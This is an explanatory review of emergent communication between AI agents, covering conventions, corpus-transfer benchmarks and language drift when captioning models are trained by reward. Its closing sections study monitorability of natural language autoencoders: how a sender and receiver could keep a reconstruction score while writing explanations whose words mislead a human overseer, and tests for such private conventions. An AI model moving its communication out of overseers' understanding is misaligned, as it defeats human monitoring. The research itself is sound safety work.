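Toquebiau and colleagues tested whether a newcomer benefits from a shared convention. They trained populations of 100 agents on the colour game with different amounts of imitation, stopping each population when it reached 95% success. They then added one new agent, which played only as a receiver, and counted the rounds it needed to reach 95% success. Newcomers took about 10,000 rounds on average without imitation and fewer than 5,000 with the most imitation, which gave the most conventional languages.

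A newcomer to a conventional population hears everyone use the same word for the same thing, and it also has fewer words to learn. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, because more imitation produces both. Either way, the result resembles the finding that new receivers learn compositional codes faster.

The symbols only loosely resemble human words. In games with faces, symbol 71 tended to go with smiling, young, blond people, and symbol 93 with older, grey-haired men. Each symbol matches a bundle of attributes that often occur together rather than a single attribute. Because senders choose a symbol by comparing the target with nine other faces, a symbol may also mean "the one most like this" rather than name a fixed kind of face.

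The model includes role switching, one of the pressures that Galke and colleagues discuss, and implements it as they proposed, with shared weights for sending and receiving. It does not limit memory enough to force agents to agree. Each agent in the game with pictures of objects has only about 52,000 weights, but receivers of that size could still learn the separate vocabularies of five senders. The model also lacks learning across generations, because the population stays the same throughout training and the newcomer arrives afterwards and never passes the language on.

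### Success with opposite meanings

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that agents playing Lewis's signalling game can switch roles, succeed every time and still attach opposite meanings to the same words. Their version has two states, red and green, and two actions, opening or closing a switch. The agents don't know which action is right for which state, and the sender never sees the receiver's action. The agents use tables of scores instead of neural networks, with separate scores for sending and receiving.

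Suppose the right action for red is to open the switch. Agent 1 sends A for red, and agent 2 has learned to open the switch when it receives A. Agent 2 sends B for red, and agent 1 has learned to open the switch when it receives B. If agent 1 received its own signal A, it would close the switch. The agents use opposite codes in the two directions, but both succeed in every round, so their reward is the same as it would be with a shared code.

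Kondylidis and colleagues ran this game 1,000 times with two agents, for 10,000 rounds each time. The agents ended up with perfect scores. In about 40% of runs they agreed on the signals, and in another 40% they had opposite codes, using each signal for opposite states. When a third agent was added for another 10,000 rounds, the agents were right only about 90% of the time on average. The failures came mainly from the runs with opposite codes, where a newcomer can't understand both of the others. The learning rule probably made recovery harder, because the agents had stopped trying random alternatives after 5,000 rounds and their old scores still counted.

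Starting with three agents prevented the problem almost completely. After 10,000 rounds, the agents succeeded in about 99% of rounds, and only 2% involved a misunderstanding of this kind. This works because each agent sends and reads messages the same way with every partner. Agent 1 has to understand agents 2 and 3, so those two must send in the same way. Agent 2 has to understand agents 1 and 3, so they must also send in the same way. All three therefore use the same code, and each reads it as the others send it. If agents 2 and 3 never play together, agent 1 can send in the opposite code from theirs. The misunderstandings returned when the researchers tested this restriction.

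This argument works only if the agents have no spare signals. With spare signals, each sender can have its own synonyms, and receivers can learn them all, as they did in the fixed-role populations of Toquebiau and colleagues. This should happen less when agents use the same weights for sending and receiving, because learning to understand a word also makes them likely to use it. Kondylidis and colleagues tested only two or three states, so the number of agents needed in a richer game is unknown. Their suggestion for two agents that must share a code is to train them with a third agent and remove it afterwards.

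## Testing the messages as training data for models of human language

Each test so far has compared emergent codes with human language on one property, such as compositionality or message length. Researchers have not agreed on which properties matter. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes how to define resemblance to human language as an open question in linguistics. Some researchers therefore use a test that doesn't require a list of properties. They train a language model on the agents' messages and measure how much this helps the model learn a human language.

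### How the test works

Researchers call the method corpus transfer, a corpus being a large collection of text. It has four steps:

1. A trained sender describes a large number of inputs, and the researchers collect its messages.
2. A new language model learns to predict each symbol in the messages from the symbols before it. This is pretraining.
3. The same model trains on a small amount of text in a human language. This is finetuning.
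4. The researchers measure how well the model predicts new text in that language and compare it with a model that skipped step 2.

The usual measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 200 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words, so lower is better. Some researchers report its natural logarithm, the cross-entropy, which is 5.3 in this case.

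A gain from pretraining on the messages means little unless it is compared with gains from other corpora. Pretraining on text in another human language gives a rough upper limit, and pretraining on random symbols tests whether any pretraining would help. Researchers also use strings of nested brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. These strings have a grammar and a vocabulary of thousands of bracket types, some much more common than others, but they have no meaning.

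The language model is trained on the messages without the pictures they describe, so it can learn which symbols tend to occur together and in what order, but not what they refer to. A good result therefore shows that the messages have useful statistical patterns, which a code could have without sharing any meanings with a human language.

### Pretraining on messages about photographs

In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 2.8 million photographs from the web. The sender could use up to 15 symbols per message from a vocabulary of 4,035, and the receiver had to find the target among 256 distractors. The agents learned with Gumbel-softmax and saw no captions. The researchers then pretrained language models on 2 to 30 million symbols of these messages and finetuned them on 2 million words or word pieces from Wikipedia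 in each of ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu.

Pretraining on 2 million symbols of the messages lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average compared with no pretraining. The same amount of Spanish Wikipedia helped less. At 5 million symbols the two were about equal for most languages, and beyond that Spanish was usually better. Going from 2 million to 30 million symbols lowered perplexity by a further 2.4% with the messages and 23.8% with Spanish. Yao and colleagues suggest that the messages are simple and repetitive, so they are easy to learn from but adding more of them teaches a model little. The messages did as well as the nested brackets or better, except for Basque and Finnish with large amounts of pretraining data.

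To find out where the gain came from, the researchers altered the messages and repeated the test in two languages with 15 million symbols.

| Pretraining corpus | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages about photographs | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages, with the symbols in each one shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random numbers (average of three runs) | 245 | 489 |
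| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Training on messages from an untrained sender hurt performance, so learning the game does make the messages more useful as training data. But messages with their symbols shuffled kept 81% of the gain in Romanian and 89% in Hebrew. Most of the benefit therefore came from which symbols appeared together rather than from their order.

Only one of the three pairs of agents that played with random numbers learned to win the game, so the average understates how useful such messages can be. That pair's messages brought the Hebrew perplexity down to 388, within one standard deviation of the result for photographs. This is only one run, but it fits the earlier finding that agents can communicate successfully about noise. It also suggests that a code with nothing to refer to can be almost as good for pretraining as a code about the visible world.

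Yao and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the gain with less computation. They took 200 snapshots of senders at various stages of training and correlated several measures with the Hebrew results. The correlation was 0.83 for how well a model could learn to translate the messages into human captions of the same pictures, 0.74 for success in the game, and 0.003 for topographic similarity. Some of the senders had barely started to learn, so the two high correlations may partly reflect the difference between trained and barely trained senders.

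In a second task, the meaning of the messages was more likely to matter. A captioning model first learned to produce the sender's message for each photograph, then to write English captions. The table gives its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human captions.

| Human captions for finetuning | No pretraining | Pretrained on messages | Pretrained on English captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
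| 50,000 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| About 500,000 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

When human captions were scarce, pretraining on the messages gave between a quarter and a half of the benefit of pretraining on English captions. When human captions were plentiful, neither kind of pretraining made much difference. The researchers kept only the part of the pretrained model that processes the picture, because keeping the part that writes the words gave worse results. The gain is therefore evidence that the messages contain useful information about pictures, but not that they resemble captions.

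### A benchmark for emergent codes

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, turned corpus transfer into a standard test that needs only a file of messages. A model with 65 million weights is pretrained on 15 million tokens (words, word pieces or emergent symbols). The program then resets the layers that represent individual tokens, erasing what the model learned about particular symbols, and finetunes the model on 2 million tokens in each of the ten languages that Yao and colleagues used. The score is the average cross-entropy.

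| Pretraining corpus | Score (lower is better) | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.18 | 178 |
| Korean, Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian | 5.19–5.24 | 179–189 |
| Hindi | 5.25 | 191 |
| Emergent code from a large discrimination game | 5.30 | 200 |
| Nested brackets (two versions) | 5.34–5.36 | 209–213 |
| Five other emergent codes | 5.36–5.38 | 213–217 |
| No pretraining | 5.43 | 228 |
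| Random symbols | 5.50 | 245 |

The ranking is roughly what one would hope for from a test of similarity to human language. The best emergent code closed about 60% of the gap between no pretraining and the average human language. The other five codes closed a quarter to a third of it and did no better than brackets.

One of those five, a corpus published by Yao and colleagues, lowered perplexity by only about 7% here, compared with 24.6% in their own experiments, even though both studies used the same human languages and the same amount of finetuning text. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the language model, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

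The best code came from a game whose objects had 12 attributes, with 100 symbols available and messages of up to 30 symbols. The code from a small version of the game, with four attributes and six symbols, scored 5.37. Richer content didn't help by itself. Two codes from Mu and Goodman's game about sets of pictures scored 5.37 and 5.38, about the same as the small version's code, although Mu and Goodman had found such codes much more systematic.

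A very orderly code can score poorly on this test. If a code has one word for each attribute value and the objects are random combinations of values, all the words are equally common, and "red" doesn't help predict whether "triangle" or "circle" comes next. Boldt and Mortensen point out that such a corpus would have the same flat word frequencies as the random symbols, and pretraining on those gave worse results than no pretraining. The model could still learn the word order if it were fixed. Human text is more predictable, partly because the things people talk about don't occur in random combinations. A poor score may therefore reflect the objects in the game as much as the code.

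The score also does not track linguistic similarity. Pretraining on Spanish and pretraining on Chinese prepared the model equally well for Romanian (5.12 in both cases), although Spanish and Romanian both descend from Latin and Chinese is unrelated to either.

To check that the benchmark predicts something practical, Boldt and Mortensen also finetuned models to translate from English into French. Better benchmark scores went with better translations in all three versions of the experiment, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.84 in absolute value. In the version with the least translation data, models pretrained on five of the six emergent codes scored between 17 and 26 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the model without pretraining scored 28. Models pretrained on the two bracket corpora scored 34 and 35, in the same range as those pretrained on human languages.

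### Searching for the best game

The large game's success suggested that better settings might produce better codes. In their 2025 search, Boldt and Mortensen used the benchmark to tune the game. A search program chose values for ten settings, such as vocabulary size, message length, number of distractors and learning rate. The researchers trained a pair of agents with those values and scored the messages, and the program used the score to choose the next combination. To save time, they tested on Danish alone, because the Danish score had predicted over 95% of the variation in the full score. Four successive searches covered 1,171 combinations.

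The three best codes beat every earlier emergent code and also the Hindi corpus, but they remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. Beating Hindi is less impressive than it sounds because the benchmark's tokenizer needed 2.1 million tokens for a text in Hindi that took 470,000 in Mandarin and 900,000 in French. Every corpus has the same number of tokens, so the Hindi corpus contains much less text. When the researchers split the text by characters instead, the three languages scored almost the same, at about the level Hindi had reached before.

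The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, affected the score most, but this has little to do with language because the learning rate affects any neural network. The most notable trend was that larger vocabularies scored better. The best codes had around 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them, whereas only one of eight earlier systems in a published collection used more than 70. Longer messages, larger networks, longer training and objects with more attributes also helped. In the best run, the objects had 11 attributes with six values each, and the receiver chose among 24 candidates.

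Boldt and Mortensen then tested which statistic best predicted the score, using 411 runs with randomly chosen settings. The strongest predictor was entropy, measured here over single symbols instead of whole messages. Its correlation with the score was −0.57, compared with −0.40 for success in the game. Lower scores are better, so runs with higher entropy or more success in the game tended to do better. Entropy alone accounts for about a third of the variation in the score, and game success alone for about a sixth.

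High entropy seems to be necessary for a good score but not sufficient, since low-entropy codes always scored badly while high-entropy codes scored anywhere from well to poorly. When the researchers tuned the game for entropy directly, they got codes about as good as Yao and colleagues' and clearly worse than those tuned for the benchmark. The need for high entropy also helps explain why small games do badly. Agents tend to send little more information than they need to win, so an easy game gives a language model little to learn from.

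*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses "human-like" in its title to mean useful for pretraining. Even the best codes lacked the word-frequency pattern of human languages, in which a few words are extremely common and a very long tail of words is rare. Many of their symbols had similar frequencies, and then the frequencies dropped abruptly to almost zero. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this partly to the game, where every object was equally likely.

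There is some evidence of a deeper likeness between emergent codes and human languages. Both tended to score close to the apparent limit for a corpus of their entropy, while artificial corpora such as brackets often fell short. The agents were not rewarded for this. However, the researchers set the limit by drawing a line along the edge of their data, and they have no theory yet of why it should hold.

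### Pretraining a model that sees and reads

Ogunleye, Vickery and Lourentzou (2025), in *Emergent Corpus Pre-Training Benefits Vision Language Models*, applied the idea to a model that handles pictures and text. They trained a sender in a referential game, pretrained the model on the sender's messages in place of human text, and then finetuned the model on human language for several tasks. One task, visual referring expression, requires the model to find the part of a picture that a phrase such as "woman with red jacket" describes. The paper reports that accuracy on this task rose by 108.6%.

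That gain is relative to a model trained from random weights on the task alone. The team's poster, *Emergent Corpus Pre-training Benefits Vision Language Modeling*, gives the absolute scores.

| Task and test set | No pretraining | Pretrained on messages | Pretrained on human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring expressions, validation | 10.0% | 23.8% | 40.2% |
| Referring expressions, test A | 13.9% | 28.9% | 45.9% |
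| Referring expressions, test B | 9.7% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Questions about pictures, validation | 49.3% | 50.6% | 56.7% |
| Questions about pictures, test | 40.8% | 45.5% | 51.3% |

The headline figure is closest to the result on test A, where accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, but the model still failed on more than two thirds of the phrases. On referring expressions, the messages gave 42% to 47% of the improvement that human language gave. On questions about pictures, they gave 17% to 45%. The messages are a useful but weaker substitute for human text when none is available.

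The paper reports a relative gain of 69.6% on a third task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture. According to the project's web page, PLAN Lab's *EC-VLM* (2025), the results came closer to those of human-language pretraining with more finetuning data.

Ogunleye and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, on emergent messages instead of captions. It scored 40.0 on VizWiz, a set of questions about pictures, about twice the score of BLIP-2, an older model. The web page describes this version as trained without natural language supervision. That can apply only to the stage in which messages replaced captions, because LLaVA is built on a language model already trained on human text and answers questions in English. BLIP-2 also differs in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages.

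The web page offers some direct evidence about meaning, which the pretraining scores can't provide. Symbol 2430 appeared repeatedly in messages about pictures of broccoli. Symbol 222 went with food in general, and the symbols after it varied with the kind of food. One three-symbol sequence went with zebras, and sometimes giraffes, regardless of its position in the message. These look more like category words than anything in the 2016 game. But they are selected examples, and without counts of how often each symbol appeared with other things, they can't show how much of the code works this way.

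## Agents that start with human language and are then trained by reward

Most of the agents described so far knew no language before they played, and outsiders couldn't read the codes they developed. Researchers have also first trained models on human text or captions, so that they already write English, and then had them play a game for reward. The aim is for the model to keep its English and learn from the game what is worth mentioning, but its messages often move away from human usage as its score rises. Researchers call this language drift.

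### Why reward alone lets language drift

Suppose the sender is a captioner, a network trained to describe photographs in English. The target shows a dog on a beach and the distractor shows a parked car. The reward is 1 if the receiver picks the dog, whether the sender writes "a dog is running on the beach" or "dog dog beach". Even "a table is running on the beach" earns 1 if the receiver has learned to connect "table" with dogs. The captioner gets no extra reward for grammar or for using words in their usual sense.

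Nothing else in REINFORCE keeps the captions English. If every message the sender might write wins equally often, the updates average to zero, so the reward neither pushes the sender away from English nor pulls it back. But each update depends on one randomly drawn message and changes weights that all captions share, so small departures from English can build up, and the receiver adjusts to them as they appear. If an odd message wins slightly more often than a proper caption, say 95% of the time instead of 90%, the reward favours it.

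### Combining captions with reward

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several ways to train a sender on both captions and reward. They used 10,000 computer-made pictures of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six captions per picture. The sender saw the target and one distractor, and the receiver had to pick the target. To test how well ordinary captions work, the researchers first had people play with pairs of similar pictures. Human receivers were right 81% of the time when the caption was picked at random from the target's captions, and 97% of the time when a person chose it with the distractor in view. English was therefore good enough for the game, as long as the sender chose a description that distinguished the target from the distractor.

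They trained senders in five ways:

- Reward only, with 100 meaningless symbols, as in the earlier games.
- Captions only. This sender never took the distractor into account.
- Captions first, then reward. The reward could change all the weights that produce captions. In one version, a penalty discouraged the sender from moving far from the original captioner's word probabilities.
- Captions and reward at the same time, like the 2016 sender that alternated between playing and labelling.
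- Reranking. The captioner's weights stayed frozen. It proposed 20 captions, and a small added network, the only part of the sender that learned from the reward, chose one of them.

Each sender learned alongside a receiver. The researchers then replaced the receiver with people and collected 400 choices per sender. These results are for similar pictures, where guessing would be right half the time.

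| Sender's training | Success with its own receiver | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Both at once, little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Both at once, equal weights | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking, captions scored directly | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

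The pair trained only on reward did best together, but people could not understand its messages. Surprisingly, all four senders whose captioning weights could change during reward training did worse when paired with people than the captioner that had never played the game. With 400 choices per sender, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance, but these gaps were seven to sixteen points.

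Only the last sender in the table clearly beat the captioner. It scores each caption by multiplying the probability that a listener who reads it will pick the target, which the sender learns from the reward, by the probability that the captioner would write it for the target. It reached 86%, close to the 87% of a simple program that chose, from the target's human captions, the one with the least overlap with the distractor's captions. This sender can only choose from captions that the captioner proposes, so Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a more general language model, whose proposals may not fit the situation.

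### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues separate three ways in which messages can drift, and they propose a measure for each.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One sender, trained on captions and then by reward without a penalty, produced a message that began "it is camping camping" and continued in that way. The researchers measured this drift with a language model that had no access to the pictures. The average log-probability of a message was −8.6 for the captioner, −442 for this sender, and −11.8 for the version trained with the penalty.

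Semantic drift changes what words refer to. For example, one of the rerankers wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Semantic drift is measured by the probability of the message given the picture, or by the share of its words that also occur in human captions of the picture. That share was 73% for the captioner and 33% for the sender trained on reward without a penalty.

In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the receiver infers more from it than a person would. To isolate this effect, the researchers had the sender choose among human-written captions of the target, so neither grammar nor word meanings could change. When only the part that chose the caption learned from the reward, the receiver picked the right picture 88% of the time and people 92%. When both agents' image networks also learned, the receiver's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to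 88%. In one round the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the receiver chose correctly. The sentence had apparently come to mean something more to the two agents, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target had darker pixels.

The four-point drop for people is small, and the growing gap between the two kinds of listener is better evidence. Measures of structural and semantic drift can't detect such an agreement, because the sentence is good English and fits the picture. Researchers need a listener from outside the pair to detect it.

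One way to prevent these pacts is to stop the receiver from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a receiver on distinctive human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new senders. With the frozen receiver, success with people rose from 81% to 86% for the reranker that scored captions directly and from 69% to 75% for the sender trained on captions and then on reward with a penalty. It hardly changed for the best reranker, and it fell from 71% to 68% for the sender trained on both at once. Freezing the receiver seems to help some senders, but the gains are close to the margin of error. *Know your audience* (2022) describes the same precaution in a game with two receivers, where the sender earns a reward when one understands the caption and the other does not.

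### Keeping words tied to pictures

The earliest careful measurements of drift come from a translation game. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained a sender to translate French into English and a receiver to translate English into German. They then gave the sender French captions of photographs, and the receiver had to produce the German captions from the sender's English alone. This is closer to a reconstruction game than to picking out a picture, but every caption had a human English version, so the researchers could measure drift at each stage of training.

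The sender learned with REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the receiver gave to the correct German sentence. Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms:

$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_1 \log p(\text{English}) + \beta_2 \log p(\text{image} \mid \text{English})$$

The second term comes from a language model and is high for fluent English. The third comes from a model that matches captions with photographs, and is high when the English fits the photograph. Each term penalizes a failure that the other allows. If the message should be about two elephants and a lion, a fluent sentence about democracy would score high on the second term, and a jumble of the right nouns might score high on the third.

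The table shows BLEU scores, here for overlap with human translations. The ranges cover four language models trained on different texts.

| Training in the game | English of the sender | German of the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and language model | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
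| Reward, language model and image term | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

With reward alone, the German score rose by eight points and the English score fell by more than half. The sender, like the agents of Chaabouni and colleagues, was not penalized for extra symbols, and its messages became so long and repetitive that the researchers had to cap them at the length of the French sentence. Its grammar suffered more than its vocabulary. On a separate set of sentences, it produced "to" in 22% of the cases where the human translation had it, compared with 62% for a sender trained with both added terms. For nouns, the figures were 38% and 43%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the sender can neglect grammar because the game mainly requires it to pass on content.

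Some words acquired new meanings. In one run, the sender wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 development sentences where the human caption had "child", and the receiver correctly produced *Kind*, the German for child. No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have made the connection themselves.

The two added terms together brought the English back to within one to four points of where it started, and the German also improved. Most of the recovery came from the language model. The image term added 1.1 to 2.0 points of English, about as much as results varied between runs, although the difference was significant in a test on paired sentences. Its effect on meaning is easier to see. Lee and colleagues found swapped words like "punk" in runs with the language model alone, but none in runs with both terms. In another example, only the sender trained with the image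 term kept the detail that a man's jacket was black.

This remedy needs extra data that pairs pictures with sentences, as well as a well-matched language model. A language model trained on Wikipedia text preserved English less well than one trained on captions.

### Learning again from a recent copy

Researchers can also limit drift without an outside judge of the language. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The method starts from agents that already know the language and repeats four steps:

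1. Copy the current agents, called the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many inputs, and train the student sender to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the student receiver adjust to the new student sender.

Because the student gets only limited practice, it should learn the regular parts of the teacher's language more easily than the oddities the teacher has just acquired. Lu and colleagues checked this by scoring the messages with a language model, and in most repetitions the student's English was more probable than its teacher's.

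A study of seeded iterated learning used the same translation game but trained the sender with a form of Gumbel-softmax. Ordinary training on the task raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2, so drift also occurs without REINFORCE. With a cap on message length, the English score fell by 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

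The main alternative at the time was to keep training on human text alongside the game, much as Lazaridou and colleagues did. With little weight on the human text, the German improved almost as much (11.8 points), but the English drifted. With more weight, the English stopped drifting and ended up to 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse. Mixing in human text thus means trading one score against the other, which Lu and colleagues' method largely avoided.

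The method has to continue throughout training on the game. When the researchers switched to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score fell sharply while the task score kept rising. The method also preserved meaning but did not improve it, and rare words still drifted. A separate model, given the English message, picked the right picture out of 20 no more accurately at the end of training than at the start.

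Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later combined the two approaches in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* to address a weakness in each. Training on human text alongside the game can collapse in its late stages, and agents trained by seeded iterated learning assign lower probability to real human text.

### Colour words under pressure

These early experiments used small networks. More recently, researchers have asked whether a game can make an existing vocabulary change the way human vocabularies do, and whether the language of much larger models also drifts.

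In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) taught agents colour words from 12,400 rounds of a game between people. In each round, one person described one of three colour patches to another with a single word. The agents then played the same game with each other and learned with REINFORCE. The reward was the log-probability that the receiver gave to the right patch, so it included no term for matching human usage.

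People adapt their words to the other colours shown. One player called a patch "green" next to a grey and a blue one, and the same patch was "sage" next to two other greens. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the agents tended to use more specific words when a distractor was close in colour. They also measured the distance between the average colour agents used a word for and the average colour people used it for, in a colour space where black and white are 100 units apart. The table gives averages over ten seeds for senders that could see the distractors throughout.

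| Measure | Agents before the game | Agents after the game | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different colour words | 12.7 | 34.5 | 49 |
| Effect of easier distractors on how specific the words are | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| Distance from human word meanings | 20.3 | 47.3 | – |

The agents used nearly three times as many words after the game, but many of the words had changed meaning. Before the game, two agents called a green patch among other greens "olive". Afterwards one called it "purple" and the other "gray", though both still called it "green" when the distractors were clearly different. The agents seem to have left common words alone where those worked and reassigned rarer ones to make the finer distinctions that the game rewarded. Part of the increase in distance may come from averaging over more words, including rare ones the agents might never have used correctly.

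Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents develop the most human-like vocabulary when they learn from human examples and then play with visible distractors. That holds for the number of words and their average breadth. But the agents adapted to distractors only about a quarter as strongly as people did, and play did not strengthen this effect. In a second experiment with equal numbers of easy and hard rounds, the effect was −0.007 before the game, −0.005 for agents that then played only hard rounds and −0.003 for those that played only easy ones. Harder rounds did make some words narrower, though, as expected if vocabularies follow need. "Pink" covered a much smaller range of colours after hard rounds than after easy ones.

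### Rewarding success and brevity

People shorten their descriptions when they refer to the same thing repeatedly. Someone who has once met a friend "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" can say "on the patio" the next time. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained multimodal models, which handle text and images, to do the same.

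The sender was a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, already trained on human text and pictures. In each of 20 rounds, it saw the same four images and described one, so each image was the target five times. Both players could see all earlier rounds. In training, the sender wrote four descriptions of each target, and a separate receiver model guessed the target from each. The researchers took the shortest description that led to a correct guess and trained the sender to prefer it to every description that was longer or had failed. This procedure trains on pairs of better and worse descriptions instead of a numerical reward, but like the reward in the games, it favors descriptions that lead to correct guesses. It also favors short ones.

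The researchers tested the sender with human listeners, using photographs and tangrams, which are abstract shapes that have no standard names. Over a game with photographs, the sender's messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of an image, listeners also responded 52% faster to photographs and 35% faster to tangrams.

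Vaduguru and colleagues found that they needed to train the sender on both success and brevity. When they trained a sender on success alone, listeners understood it well, but its messages grew 7% longer during the game. A sender trained on brevity alone was so terse that its listener, which was another AI model in this test, did little better than chance.

Of the trained systems described here, this one has the best evidence that its language stayed human, because people who had no part in the training understood it and did better as the game went on. Its messages increasingly dropped articles and prepositions, which would count as structural drift when measured with a language model. But people playing such games drop the same words, so messages can move away from full sentences and still be human language.

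The design probably explains much of this result. The researchers trained the receiver on human captions beforehand, and only the sender learned from the simulated games, so the two could not adapt to each other. The conventions also form within a game, from rounds that both players have seen. A person who joins the game sees "the eighth floor patio" shortened to "the patio", but nobody outside the pair could have known what "Mike has a hat" had come to mean. The researchers also shuffled the images before each guess so that the receiver could not learn to repeat the letter paired with an earlier description without looking at the picture.

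### One model in both roles

Das, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing MLLMs via Reinforced Multimodal Reference Game*, used a referential game to train multimodal models to recognise a particular user's things, such as their dog. A model's description of the dog often mentions that it is lying on a sofa, which doesn't help to recognise it elsewhere. In the game, one model plays both sender and receiver, and it is rewarded when the description matches a very different view of the same thing and does not match similar-looking things.

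Both parts of this reward have precedents in the smaller games, namely the different photographs of one concept and the distractors that resemble the target. Das and colleagues report the best results to date on three personalisation benchmarks, including on kinds of pictures absent from training.

Those results are evidence that the descriptions are useful to the model. They don't show whether the model still uses words as people do, because the same model writes and reads the descriptions and could consistently use a word in a nonstandard way. A test of the language would need a person, or at least a different model, as the receiver.

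### Why a reconstruction score cannot fix what words mean

Researchers have recently begun to train models to describe the inner workings of other models in English, and it matters whether those descriptions mean what they appear to mean. In the method, called a natural language autoencoder, one model reads an activation, the list of numbers inside a language model at one point in a text, and writes a short explanation in English. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The two models first learn from explanations written by another language model, then train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this is a reconstruction game, with the first model as sender and the second as receiver. However, the explanations are meant for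 a person checking what the language model is doing, and that person takes no part in the training.

His central argument concerns consistent relabelling. Let σ be any rule that turns each possible text into another text, with no two texts turned into the same one. Change the sender so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and change the receiver so that it undoes σ before it reads. In symbols, with $S$ for the sender and $R$ for the receiver,

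$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ S) = R \circ S$$

The two changes cancel, so the new pair rebuilds exactly the same activation from every input. Any score that depends only on the input and the rebuilt activation is also the same.

For example, suppose the original explanation reads "the user asks about trademark law", and σ swaps "trademark" and "copyright". The new sender writes "the user asks about copyright law", which gives a human reader a false belief. The new receiver swaps the words back and rebuilds the activation as accurately as before. Swapping symbols 17 and 4 in both agents' codes leaves the game's outcome unchanged for the same reason. Here the symbols are English words that people think they already understand, and a high score doesn't show whether they do.

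The argument also helps to explain why the remedies for drift work as well as they do. Each adds something that a relabelling would change:

- A language model penalises a relabelling that produces strange English, but "copyright" is as fluent as "trademark", so a swap like this one can pass. That fits Lee and colleagues' finding that words still changed meaning with the language model alone.
- A price on length has no effect on swaps between words of equal length.
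- A check against pictures detects a swap if the picture shows the difference.
- A frozen receiver trained on human captions can't undo the relabelling, so the sender loses reward when it departs from the usage that this receiver learned.

The proof shows that the score permits a scrambled code, but training may not produce one. A sender that starts in English has little reason to swap words systematically, and Denamganaï notes that better reconstruction might still go with clearer explanations among the systems that training produces. He cites one experiment, by Zhang and Turner, that suggests the danger is real. Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder from implausible explanations, and it recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for the standard version. Judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

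### Looking for private conventions

Denamganaï then tested two published autoencoders, one for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, on just under 100 conversations each. For every conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight altered versions of each account, every one containing one or two false claims. A reader had to rank the true account above the altered ones using only the autoencoder's explanation. The score is the reader's improvement over a baseline, as a fraction of the improvement that perfect ranking would give. The baseline is the reader's result when given the explanation of a different conversation.

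One test for private conventions used the receivers as readers. Each receiver converted the explanation and the candidate accounts into activations, then chose the account whose activation was closest to the explanation's. If a sender and receiver share meanings that outsiders don't know, the sender's own receiver should do better than the receiver from the other system.

For Qwen's explanations, the partner's and the outsider's scores differed by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. For Gemma's explanations, the partner scored 12.2 points higher than the outsider, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 19.9. Denamganaï concludes that Gemma's pair shares conventions that an outside reader misses, while Qwen's pair has no such conventions.

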